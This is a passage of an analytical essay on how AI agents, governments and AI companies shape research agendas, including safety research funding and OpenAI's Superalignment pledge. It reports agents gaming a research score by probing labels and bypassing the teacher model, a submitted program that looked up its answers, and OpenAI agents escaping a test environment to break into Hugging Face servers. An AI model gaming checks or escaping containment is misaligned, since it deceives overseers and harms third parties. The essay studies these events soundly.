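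President Trump launched the program by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. According to Jeannot, the program involves tens of billions of dollars and 17 national laboratories, with Nvidia and OpenAI among its partners. It aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Jeannot gives its fields as energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security, quantum computing and modernizing the electricity grid, citing the department's published list of national challenges. Rick Stevens, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, is one of the program's principal architects, but Jeannot attributes its priorities to geopolitics, above all to competition with China.

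Jeannot argues that such a program takes control of the scientific agenda. Funding and fashion have always influenced what scientists study, but thousands of researchers have still followed their own curiosity, and he credits them with penicillin, the discovery of prions and the link between bacteria and stomach ulcers. A large AI infrastructure has no such researchers, and its industrial partners prefer questions that are easy to compute and likely to make money, so he expects research on other questions to fall behind.

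Jeannot's main example is climate science, which he says the program deliberately leaves out. The administration that designed the program has downgraded climate research, withdrawn from international commitments and steered the Department of Energy toward other work. Jeannot adds that a system projected to use as much energy as dozens of nuclear reactors produce will speed up research in many fields, but not in climate science, which studies the effects of that energy use.

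The omission of climate science from the list is good evidence that politicians can keep a subject out of a large program. It is weaker evidence that automation increases their power to do so, because the same administration also cut climate research done by people. The program could still reduce emissions through better batteries and a modern grid, whatever its motives, but that work wouldn't show how fast ice sheets are melting.

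The lasting disadvantage that Jeannot predicts for every field outside the program would be new, but it is too early to observe. He argues that the infrastructure will outlast the administration that built it and constrain whatever comes later. But he also notes that computing hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years and that models need regular retraining. A later government could use the same computers for climate models, or replace them within one presidential term. Automated laboratories and large datasets last longer and are harder to repurpose. If Jeannot is right, the gap between fields inside and outside the program should keep growing even after the government's priorities change.

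## What happens when AI systems propose the questions

A government or company that sets a research program's priorities still has to turn them into specific questions, and it can leave that step to AI agents. Some control over the research agenda may then pass to the agents, or to whatever influences which questions they choose. Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan examined this in the experiment reported in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*.

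### What the instructions decide

In each of five runs, Fujimura suggested that an AI agent use open data to study societal problems, and let it choose the question. The agent listed recent technologies, looked for problems outside computer science that they might help with, and wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions. It scored these on qualities such as impact and novelty, asked a different AI model to criticize the top five, and then chose one itself. It carried out the study and wrote a paper without research advice from a person. Fujimura reported all five runs, not only the best.

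The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage, but their final choices were much less varied. Four of the five studies used AlphaEarth, Google DeepMind's set of numerical summaries of satellite images, and two of those four also used the same American wetland inventory. The agents rejected many other candidates because they could not get the data or software. One agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because the software wasn't accessible. Anyone who releases a large, well-documented dataset may therefore influence what agents study without giving them instructions.

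Fujimura had developed the system over 13 earlier runs, revising the instructions along the way. Across four of these runs, small changes to the sentences about the research area came with large shifts in topic.

| What the instructions asked for | Model | What the candidates were about |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "problems of the AI era" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents |
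| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 about AI behavior or research practice |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | gpt-6.1-sol | 11 of 15 about computer systems, none about AI |
| Any field, with a hint to look at societal problems | gpt-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 about societal problems |

These runs can't show which words mattered, because Fujimura also changed other parts of the instructions, and sometimes the model, and never removed the research field without adding the hint about societal problems. As a rough comparison, seven pairs of candidates matched when the field stayed the same from one run to the next, although neither agent could see the other's work, and none matched after Fujimura added the hint.

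The agents also took cues that Fujimura had not meant as guidance. In one computer science run, 7 of the 15 candidates were about subjects such as storage and compression, which resembled the run's own limits. When Claude Opus 5.5 received instructions in Japanese to look at societal problems, 14 of its 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data. None of the candidates from OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol did.

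People gave the agents in the five final runs more than a sentence or two of guidance. The instructions ran to about 7,300 words, with another 2,400 on how to formulate a question, and they favored recent technologies, public data and judgments that the agent could check against known facts. Fujimura attributes the agents' reliance on the same few resources partly to this procedure. The experiment therefore shows that agents can choose a workable question using criteria that a person wrote. The first development run came closest to testing an agent without such criteria. Given no field or selection procedure, the agent listed two questions, chose a variation on a classic probability puzzle, and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

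Two other AI models reviewed the five papers. On a five-point scale, their average ratings for the questions were 3.2 and 3.4, and all but one of their 20 reviews described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura has not yet compared these ratings with people's judgments, but thinks the system is weakest at choosing questions that matter.

### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

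A much larger group of agents worked together from mid-August to November 2026. alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers, led the study and published it as a preprint, "A Society of AI Scientists". Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that operators at 35 laboratories chose the research topics, budgets and hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote hypotheses, ran experiments, reviewed one another's work and started a journal. Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that their 936 studies ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research. Most of the experiments involved small language models, so the agents could check the results by running code.

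The agents were good at checking studies when they could examine the code or data. Within 15 minutes, the journal's agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each, including a program that looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into programs and ran them on the stored data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion. Reviewers that read only the text did worse, catching the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raising the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The agents also often misread their own results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed.

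Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents introduced far fewer novel concepts than people do. The strongest figures come from continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Only 20% of the agents' 125 main studies introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. But leading conferences, which select partly for novelty, had accepted all of the human papers, while the agents' studies had been through no comparable selection.

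A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with ordinary human preprints. On a 10-point scale, AI judges who did not know who had written each paper rated the human papers only 0.39 points higher on novelty and the agents' papers about two points higher on rigor. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Agents probably produce fewer new ideas than people, but the difference may be much smaller than the gap between 20% and 90%.

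Polanyi expected researchers who watch one another's work to spread out over the openings it creates. In controlled trials, however, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Polanyi's argument may depend on researchers noticing different openings, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so they may have noticed similar ones. The community's rules also affected the agents' behavior. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often.

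*A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes giving agents more say in choosing research questions. They would compete for computing time by submitting proposals, which other agents would review before any work began. A person would only announce calls for proposals and control the total budget. Politicians and scientists share control at NIH in a similar way. Agents would have real influence over the agenda, but the person could take it back by rewriting a call.

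### Khosrowi's four concerns

People who still make every decision can also lose influence if they simply follow an AI system's suggestions. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi raises four concerns about systems that predict discoveries or recommend questions to scientists.

He first argues that a useful recommendation has to change what scientists do. A prediction can then come true because scientists followed it. If a system forecasts that a topic will grow, and fifty laboratories take it up for that reason, the forecast is accurate whether or not the topic was worth studying. Accuracy therefore can't show that the advice was good, and nobody can observe what the laboratories would have done without it.

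This reasoning is sound, but experiments, which Khosrowi recommends, could avoid the problem. A funder could show recommendations to a random half of a group of scientists and later compare what each half discovered, instead of counting how many took up the topic. Myers used a similar comparison to study research grants.

The second concern is that many of these systems learn to predict what scientists will study from records of what they have published and cited. Those records depend on funding, fashion and personal connections as well as on merit, so a topic that is likely to attract scientists isn't necessarily worth their attention. Developers who turn such predictions into recommendations are treating a topic's likely popularity as a sign of its merit.

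Research on human genes supports this. Stoeger and colleagues found that scientists have favored genes that are easy to study. A system that learned to predict the next popular gene would therefore tend to recommend familiar ones. The objection is weaker against systems with other aims. Khosrowi describes one, by Sourati and Evans, that can suggest promising ideas scientists are unlikely to think of unaided, but he points out that an idea isn't good just because scientists are unlikely to think of it.

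Khosrowi also doubts that these systems can be very original. They learn from existing work, so they may combine familiar ideas well but rarely find a new way to think about a subject. If many scientists rely on a few such systems, their questions may become more similar. The AI proofs of 2026 are evidence against the claim about originality, since experts found some of the methods strange and new, but people had supplied the questions. When agents supplied them, in Fujimura's runs and the study of 936 agents, reviewers found less novelty.

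Khosrowi's last concern is that a question's importance depends on moral and political values, which people often work out during the research itself. For example, computer scientists recognized many problems of bias and fairness only as machine learning advanced, and this changed what they studied. Users also can't easily tell what values lie behind an AI system's recommendations. He concludes that if science should serve human needs, people have to remain heavily involved in setting its agenda.

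One reply is that people could state their values first and let the system choose questions to match. Khosrowi objects that values may change partway through a project, and that hurried scientists may not stop to reflect on theirs. He adds that existing systems mostly don't let users specify values. That objection is no longer strong, because Fujimura's instructions told agents to score each question's impact and to say how each possible answer would change a decision. People can also revise such instructions during a project if their values change.

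The argument about values also leaves open whose values should count. A company that tells its AI agents to look for profitable drugs keeps people in charge of the research agenda, but patients who can't pay have no more say than before.

Khosrowi acknowledges that human scientists have many of the same faults, but he answers that automation spreads a fault much more widely. He also thinks faults may be easier to correct in machines. Both points apply to neglected genes, because a single instruction could send a thousand agents to the most popular genes or to the least studied ones.

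### Curiosity as a computable aim

The physicist Mario Krenn wants to give artificial scientists something like curiosity of their own. In 2014, he and his fellow students had spent months trying to design an experiment to observe a particular quantum state. He then gave the problem to a program he called Melvin, which found a design overnight, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* The design was asymmetric, and Krenn's adviser thought the group had missed it because of a bias toward symmetry. The experiment eventually worked. But Krenn had supplied the question, and his colleague Robert Fickler believed the group could have found the design without the program.

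In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) propose turning curiosity, surprise and interest into quantities a computer can maximize. Programmers already produce a simple kind of curiosity by rewarding an agent for actions whose results it can't predict well. Agents with this reward have learned to play many computer games without using the score.

Computer scientists measure surprise in two main ways. Shannon's surprisal, −log₂ *p*, depends on how improbable an observation was. Bayesian surprise depends on how much the observation changes the observer's beliefs:

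Σ *P*(*h* | data) × log₂ [*P*(*h* | data) / *P*(*h*)]

Here *P*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the observation, *P*(*h* | data) is its probability afterward, and the sum covers all the hypotheses. A lottery draw with odds of one in a million has a surprisal of about 20 bits, but it changes nobody's beliefs about how lotteries work, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. An experiment that raises confidence in a theory from 50% to 90% has a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits. An agent might just watch lottery draws if it sought surprisal, but it would look for experiments that could change its beliefs if it sought Bayesian surprise.

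An aim like this would address part of Khosrowi's second concern, because it is explicit and doesn't reward a topic for being popular. It would not help an agent judge importance, because the experiment is worth 0.53 bits whether the theory is about a vaccine or about shuffling cards.

Interest is harder to define. Krenn's group asked more than 100 research group leaders to rate over 4,000 ideas from an AI system. About a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5, though most scored 1. The system could still be useful, since scientists can discard the bad ideas quickly. But a high rating doesn't show that an idea would lead to useful research, and Krenn and Champion say they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting. Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist, refused to take part. She expected a faster supply of AI ideas to make science "less disruptive, less human and less diverse."

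In Acemoglu's model, scientists with unusual tastes take up neglected subjects. AI agents with different kinds of curiosity could do the same, which is an economic reason to want curious machines. But an owner can remove an agent's curiosity by changing a setting. Krenn and Champion themselves expect people to keep choosing the broad directions of research and dividing up its resources.

### An agenda that nobody chose

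Training can make a model favor some questions over others even if its developer never intended this. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. One is that journals publish mostly successes, so models learn little about what scientists tried and abandoned. Failed experiments can be useful training data. In 2016, a model that chemists had trained on unpublished failures predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

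Developers then train models to give answers that human raters prefer, which makes the answers less varied. They also reward models for results that a program can check, such as working code. These rewards may make models favor questions with checkable answers, as companies do when they test models, but the evidence for this effect is only indirect.

Scientists could escape one model's habits by consulting several models if each had different habits. Bisht and colleagues tested whether models' habits differ, using 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They gave each model about 100 papers on materials science and biology and asked it for new hypotheses extending each paper. They measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity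 of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

They also estimated how many distinct hypotheses each set contained, using a measure called the Vendi score. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten that have nothing in common score 10. For two hypotheses with similarity *s*, the score is

exp(−*a* ln *a* − *b* ln *b*), where *a* = (1 + *s*)/2 and *b* = (1 − *s*)/2

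At a similarity of 0.72, two hypotheses therefore count as 1.5 distinct ones, and at 0.64 they count as 1.6.

| Source of ten hypotheses | Distinct hypotheses, materials papers | Distinct hypotheses, biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten different models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Consulting nine more models added less than one distinct hypothesis, which is good evidence that switching between models brings little variety. It doesn't show that people would do better, because no people did the task, and every model started from the same paper, which limited how different the hypotheses could be. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* compared AI ideas with human papers and suggests that people would offer more variety. Bisht and colleagues didn't test whether training on raters' preferences caused the similarity. Another possible cause is that the models have learned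 from much the same literature.

A funder can counteract some of this through instructions. Fujimura's procedure limited each field to at most a third of the candidates, and the candidates were varied. The variety disappeared when the agents selected among them, so a funder could similarly limit each field's share of the final choices, or draw at random from the candidates that passed a basic check.

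Bisht and colleagues also propose a public register in which AI systems would have to record each hypothesis before testing it. Funders could then see when many agents were working on the same idea, and developers could use the record to train models to pursue more varied ideas. The register might work better if it listed hypotheses without showing how well each was doing, because agents in the alphaXiv study crowded around an early leader when they could see scores.

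## How AI companies divide their research between safety and everything else

AI companies also decide how much of their own research goes to safety-relevant questions, meaning questions whose answers would help prevent serious harm from AI systems or their use. Outsiders mostly have to estimate that share from publications. The available counts define safety differently, and none of them measures spending.

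### Counting safety papers

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), the most direct attempt to measure this split, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's website, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers on Google DeepMind's publication list. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. By this estimate, safety's share of research has grown at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but has shrunk at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

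Anthropic's decline may not be real. The company puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that the count missed, and its product teams may have started to publish more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, suggests the opposite in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index lists company papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, but leaves out work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

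| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three companies wrote 114 of the 127 papers. The institute didn't count the companies' other research, so these numbers don't show what share of each company's research was about safety. The institute's panel of seven experts gave no company, including these three, a grade above D+ for existential safety, a category that includes safety research and plans for keeping very capable systems under control.

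Safety has grown quickly as a share of machine learning research. A public tracker released in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019 and 8.3% at the first two conferences of 2026. Of the 954 searchable safety papers from 2026, only 150 had a verified link to an AI company, safety group or funder on the tracker's list, so most of the growth seems to come from elsewhere.

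Safety's share is higher when the definition includes work on bias and reliability. Using this broader definition, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that safety made up 16% of generative AI papers from five large companies and 12% of those from six American universities.

None of these percentages says much about spending. Suppose that safety gets a share *s* of a company's research budget, that a dollar buys the same number of results in any subject, and that the company publishes a fraction *a* of its safety results and *b* of the rest. Safety's share of its publications is then

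*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If a company spends 5% of its research budget on safety and publishes half of that work but only 5% of everything else, safety makes up 34% of its publications. If it then starts publishing 10% of its other work, the figure falls to 21%, even though its spending hasn't changed. Companies have a reason to publish safety work more freely, because methods that make models more capable are valuable to competitors. But they also hold back some safety results that could help attackers. The safety share of Google DeepMind's publications looks low partly because it publishes a lot of natural science.

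Companies disclose few figures. The institute asked companies in a survey how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five responded, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but didn't give their sizes. Some companies disclose what they give to outside researchers. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and in February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a British government program for independent research. We can infer little from these amounts about what either company spends on its own safety work.

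### Which safety questions companies study

Strauss and colleagues examined both the topics and the amount of research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and a language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They split credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

Companies had increasingly concentrated their research on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing models before release. Universities did most of the work on bias. The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI that people already have access to. The table shows the number of papers and, in brackets, the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers.

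| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (14.8) | 9 (5.9) |
| Misinformation | 53 (14.8) | 8 (5.2) |
| Finance | 36 (10.1) | 9 (5.9) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behavior | 16 (4.5) | 6 (3.9) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (7.8) | 24 (15.7) |

Relative to their size, companies published much less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, but twice as much on hallucinations and coding errors, the faults most likely to annoy a paying customer. Hardly anyone was studying persuasion or addiction. These comparisons rest on small numbers and a crude keyword search, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were classified as safety research.

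Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons not to look closely at harm from products already on sale. The companies' records of real conversations could reveal bias or manipulation, which would invite lawsuits. Outside researchers want to study these problems but can't get the records. In the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) also attribute the shift to concern about existential risk. Someone who believes that a future model could escape human control has a good reason to work on alignment rather than on today's financial chatbots.

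Companies may have started to fill one of these gaps since the study's data ended. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now tests new models for how they handle self-harm and emotional dependence over long conversations. It also offered $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, which works out to less than $2,000 per application. By then, families had sued OpenAI and Google over suicides. The lawsuits may have given companies a reason of their own to study a question they had neglected, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

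### Predicting neglect from incentives

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to predict which safety questions companies would keep neglecting. They sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 into approaches to safety. They then asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, help the company comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Where an approach had few papers and all three incentives were weak, they expected progress to depend on governments, universities or charities.

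The largest group of papers, about 39%, was about training models on human feedback, because this safety technique turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Companies also work on safety testing because the European Union's AI Act requires it for some models and because they would rather design the tests themselves, though they might make them too easy. A reputation for safety also helps them attract customers and technical recruits.

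AI companies have reasons to avoid some safety research. Some of it takes years to produce benefits, and some would make products worse. For example, an AI system that never tried to acquire resources or pursue a goal persistently might be safer, but it would be less useful for managing a supply chain. Some findings are also unwelcome. If a company shows that its standard safety training fails to remove deception from a model, regulators can use the result to argue for tighter rules, and a court may later find the company negligent because it knew about the problem.

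Delaney and colleagues predicted three lasting gaps.

| Approach | Papers, 2022–24 | Main reason for neglect | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or harmful in order to study them) | 1 | Bad publicity, regulation and liability | Largely filled at Anthropic |
| Multi-agent safety (harm that arises when AI systems interact) | 0 | Hard to tell which company is to blame | Probably still open |
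| Safety by design (systems built so that their safety can be proved) | 2 | Slow, speculative and no help to current products | Probably still open |

They seem to have been wrong about model organisms. Anthropic has since released one for other researchers to practice on, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mentor outside researchers on the subject. It may now be more neglected outside the companies than inside them. Only 5 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker are in this category, though the tracker assigns each paper to only one category.

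Of those conference papers, 45 were about multi-agent safety, and none of the safety teams and projects OpenAI listed for the institute is named after it. This neglected subject became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The gap in research may be smaller than it looks, because Google DeepMind has long had a team working on interactions between agents, and the 2024 count missed its papers.

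Safety by design has attracted other funders, as Delaney and colleagues hoped. A British government agency committed £59 million to one version of it, and Google DeepMind's fund for outside researchers lists safety guarantees among its priorities.

Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm, but they were right to leave control out of the gaps they predicted would last. By 2026, OpenAI was using a powerful model to read the conversations, reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents and flag suspicious behavior. A company that lets agents work on its own computers has an obvious private reason to fund this monitoring.

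The method may have failed for model organisms because Delaney and colleagues misjudged the publicity. Another possible reason is that they deliberately left out what employees and leaders believe, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. They did suspect that Anthropic's values explained why it had produced most of the papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Such beliefs could also lead people to study deceptive models despite the legal risk.

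Beliefs matter most when the other incentives don't reflect the research's full value. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. It is worth $100 million to society, but only $5 million to a company that would bear 5% of the loss. Managers who look only at profit will refuse it unless it brings in another $5 million through better products or a better reputation. They will want still more if the results could be used as evidence in court. Companies also have reason to avoid delays. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when their models approach dangerous thresholds, in some cases because competitors might carry on.

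### What researchers can do about it

Safety researchers can resist these incentives by choosing which projects they work on, objecting to decisions, resigning, or talking to outsiders. Most of these methods work only if losing the researchers would harm the company.

Employees can be very powerful when enough of them agree. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that OpenAI executives once considered playing world powers off against one another to get funding, and dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. But employees as a group don't necessarily want what the safety researchers want. When OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. According to Fortune (2024), the company then removed three board members who had focused on the safety of advanced AI.

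### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it never received close to the 20% of computing power the company had promised it (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more between budgets. The team published some research but had to give up its more ambitious ideas. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at the company, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for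 computing power. Another said the shortage had been there from the start.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said safety work needed to keep improving. They favored testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions.

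In a letter posted on Senator Brian Schatz's website, five senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. The company replied that it was keeping its promise over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It said the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for a single team. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

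OpenAI's account has some support. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also said that many teams would contribute, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But OpenAI dedicated the computing to aligning superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, or whether most of it might arrive in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total has since grown tenfold, the same amount is now 2% of the total. OpenAI has published no figures that would let anyone check.

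Whatever the pledge meant, the team could choose its questions but not how much computing power to spend on them. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic, a competitor where they could continue the research. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' shares if they criticized the company. After journalists reported this, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change its paperwork.

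### The October 2026 dismissals

Employees who stay can also talk to outsiders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The same month, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

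By October 2, outlets including Tech Times UK, in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), were reporting that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

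The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they fear OpenAI's communication about the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

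Neither side has disclosed what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge whether they broke a reasonable rule. Companies need some confidentiality. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that even the outside evaluators who test its models before release need its approval to publish the results. But a reasonable rule can still discourage people from talking. An employee who isn't sure what the rule allows will probably share much less than it permits, so an outside investigator will learn less.

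### What leverage remains when agents do the work

To recruit good safety researchers, AI companies have had to offer them some choice of projects, as Bell Labs did with its researchers. AI agents don't need to be recruited. If agents come to do most of the coding and testing in safety research, a company will lose less labor when a researcher resigns, and it can assign that researcher's project to agents the next day or drop it.

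The Superalignment team ran short of computing power rather than people, and automation should make such shortages more common. Everyone on a team of 25 people can get something done without asking for more computing power, but a researcher who works by directing AI agents can do almost nothing without it. The executive who approves the computing budget would have more control over which safety questions get studied, even if the company never fires anyone.

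The people who remain may be harder to replace, though. If ten researchers direct work that once took two hundred, a company that loses one of them loses a tenth of its human judgment about safety instead of half a percent. Ten people could also act together more easily, but a company could choose ten people for their loyalty much more easily than two hundred.

Resigning may become more useful, since a former employee with a few AI subscriptions can continue some projects alone that would once have taken a team. But they can't study unreleased models or real users' conversations, because the company controls access to both.

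Talking to outsiders could become riskier for AI company employees. Anthropic has promised that, once its models can automate research and development in key fields, it will keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to check them for worrying behavior by both people and AI systems. This is a sensible precaution against a model sabotaging research or an employee stealing a model, but the records would also make it much easier to identify someone who had warned a journalist or regulator.

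OpenAI has also experimented with training agents to report their own misbehavior. This could reveal problems that no employee would notice, but the company receives the reports and decides who else sees them. An outside evaluator with a legal right to read such records wouldn't have to rely on an employee willing to risk their job. METR had no such right in the Hugging Face case and could investigate only because OpenAI had asked it to.

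## Which safety questions automation leaves unanswered, and who could pay for them

AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety research, and AI agents can now do part of it cheaply. Whether automation extends to the remaining safety questions depends mainly on whether anyone can check the answers and whether anyone gains by paying for them. The table gives an example of each combination.

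| | Someone gains by paying | Nobody has enough private reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is easy to check | How can a developer stop a chatbot from obeying harmful requests disguised as role-play? | Can AI break a little-studied cipher that many devices rely on? |
| Answer is hard to check | Is a company's next model safe to release? | How does growing up with AI affect young people's relationships and learning? |

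A chatbot that obeys disguised requests embarrasses its developer, and researchers can count how often it obeys them. A published cipher is free to use, so the benefit of testing it is spread across millions of users, none of whom gains enough to pay for the test. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) warns that many ciphers now in use have had too little scrutiny, and attackers with AI could find the weaknesses first. A company must decide whether to release its next model even though no test can settle how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. AI's effects on young people will take years to appear, and companies that sell chatbots may not like what researchers find.

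### Research with a score to improve

The best results so far come from problems where agents can measure their own progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small language model, the teacher, labels examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the score was

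(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's, and *c* is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and scored 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments and shared their findings, but they did much better when each began with a different vague suggestion from the researchers. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas.

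The score of 0.97 overstates how useful the methods are. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well. On other tasks, their best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but only 0.47 for coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it made no significant difference. Some agents also cheated. One told the student to ignore the teacher and pick the most common answer, and others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught these tricks but had not predicted any of them.

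*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that developers already measure, including deception, flattery and claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues scored an agent's method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, then took the geometric mean of those results. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 42% but the geometric mean is 26%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

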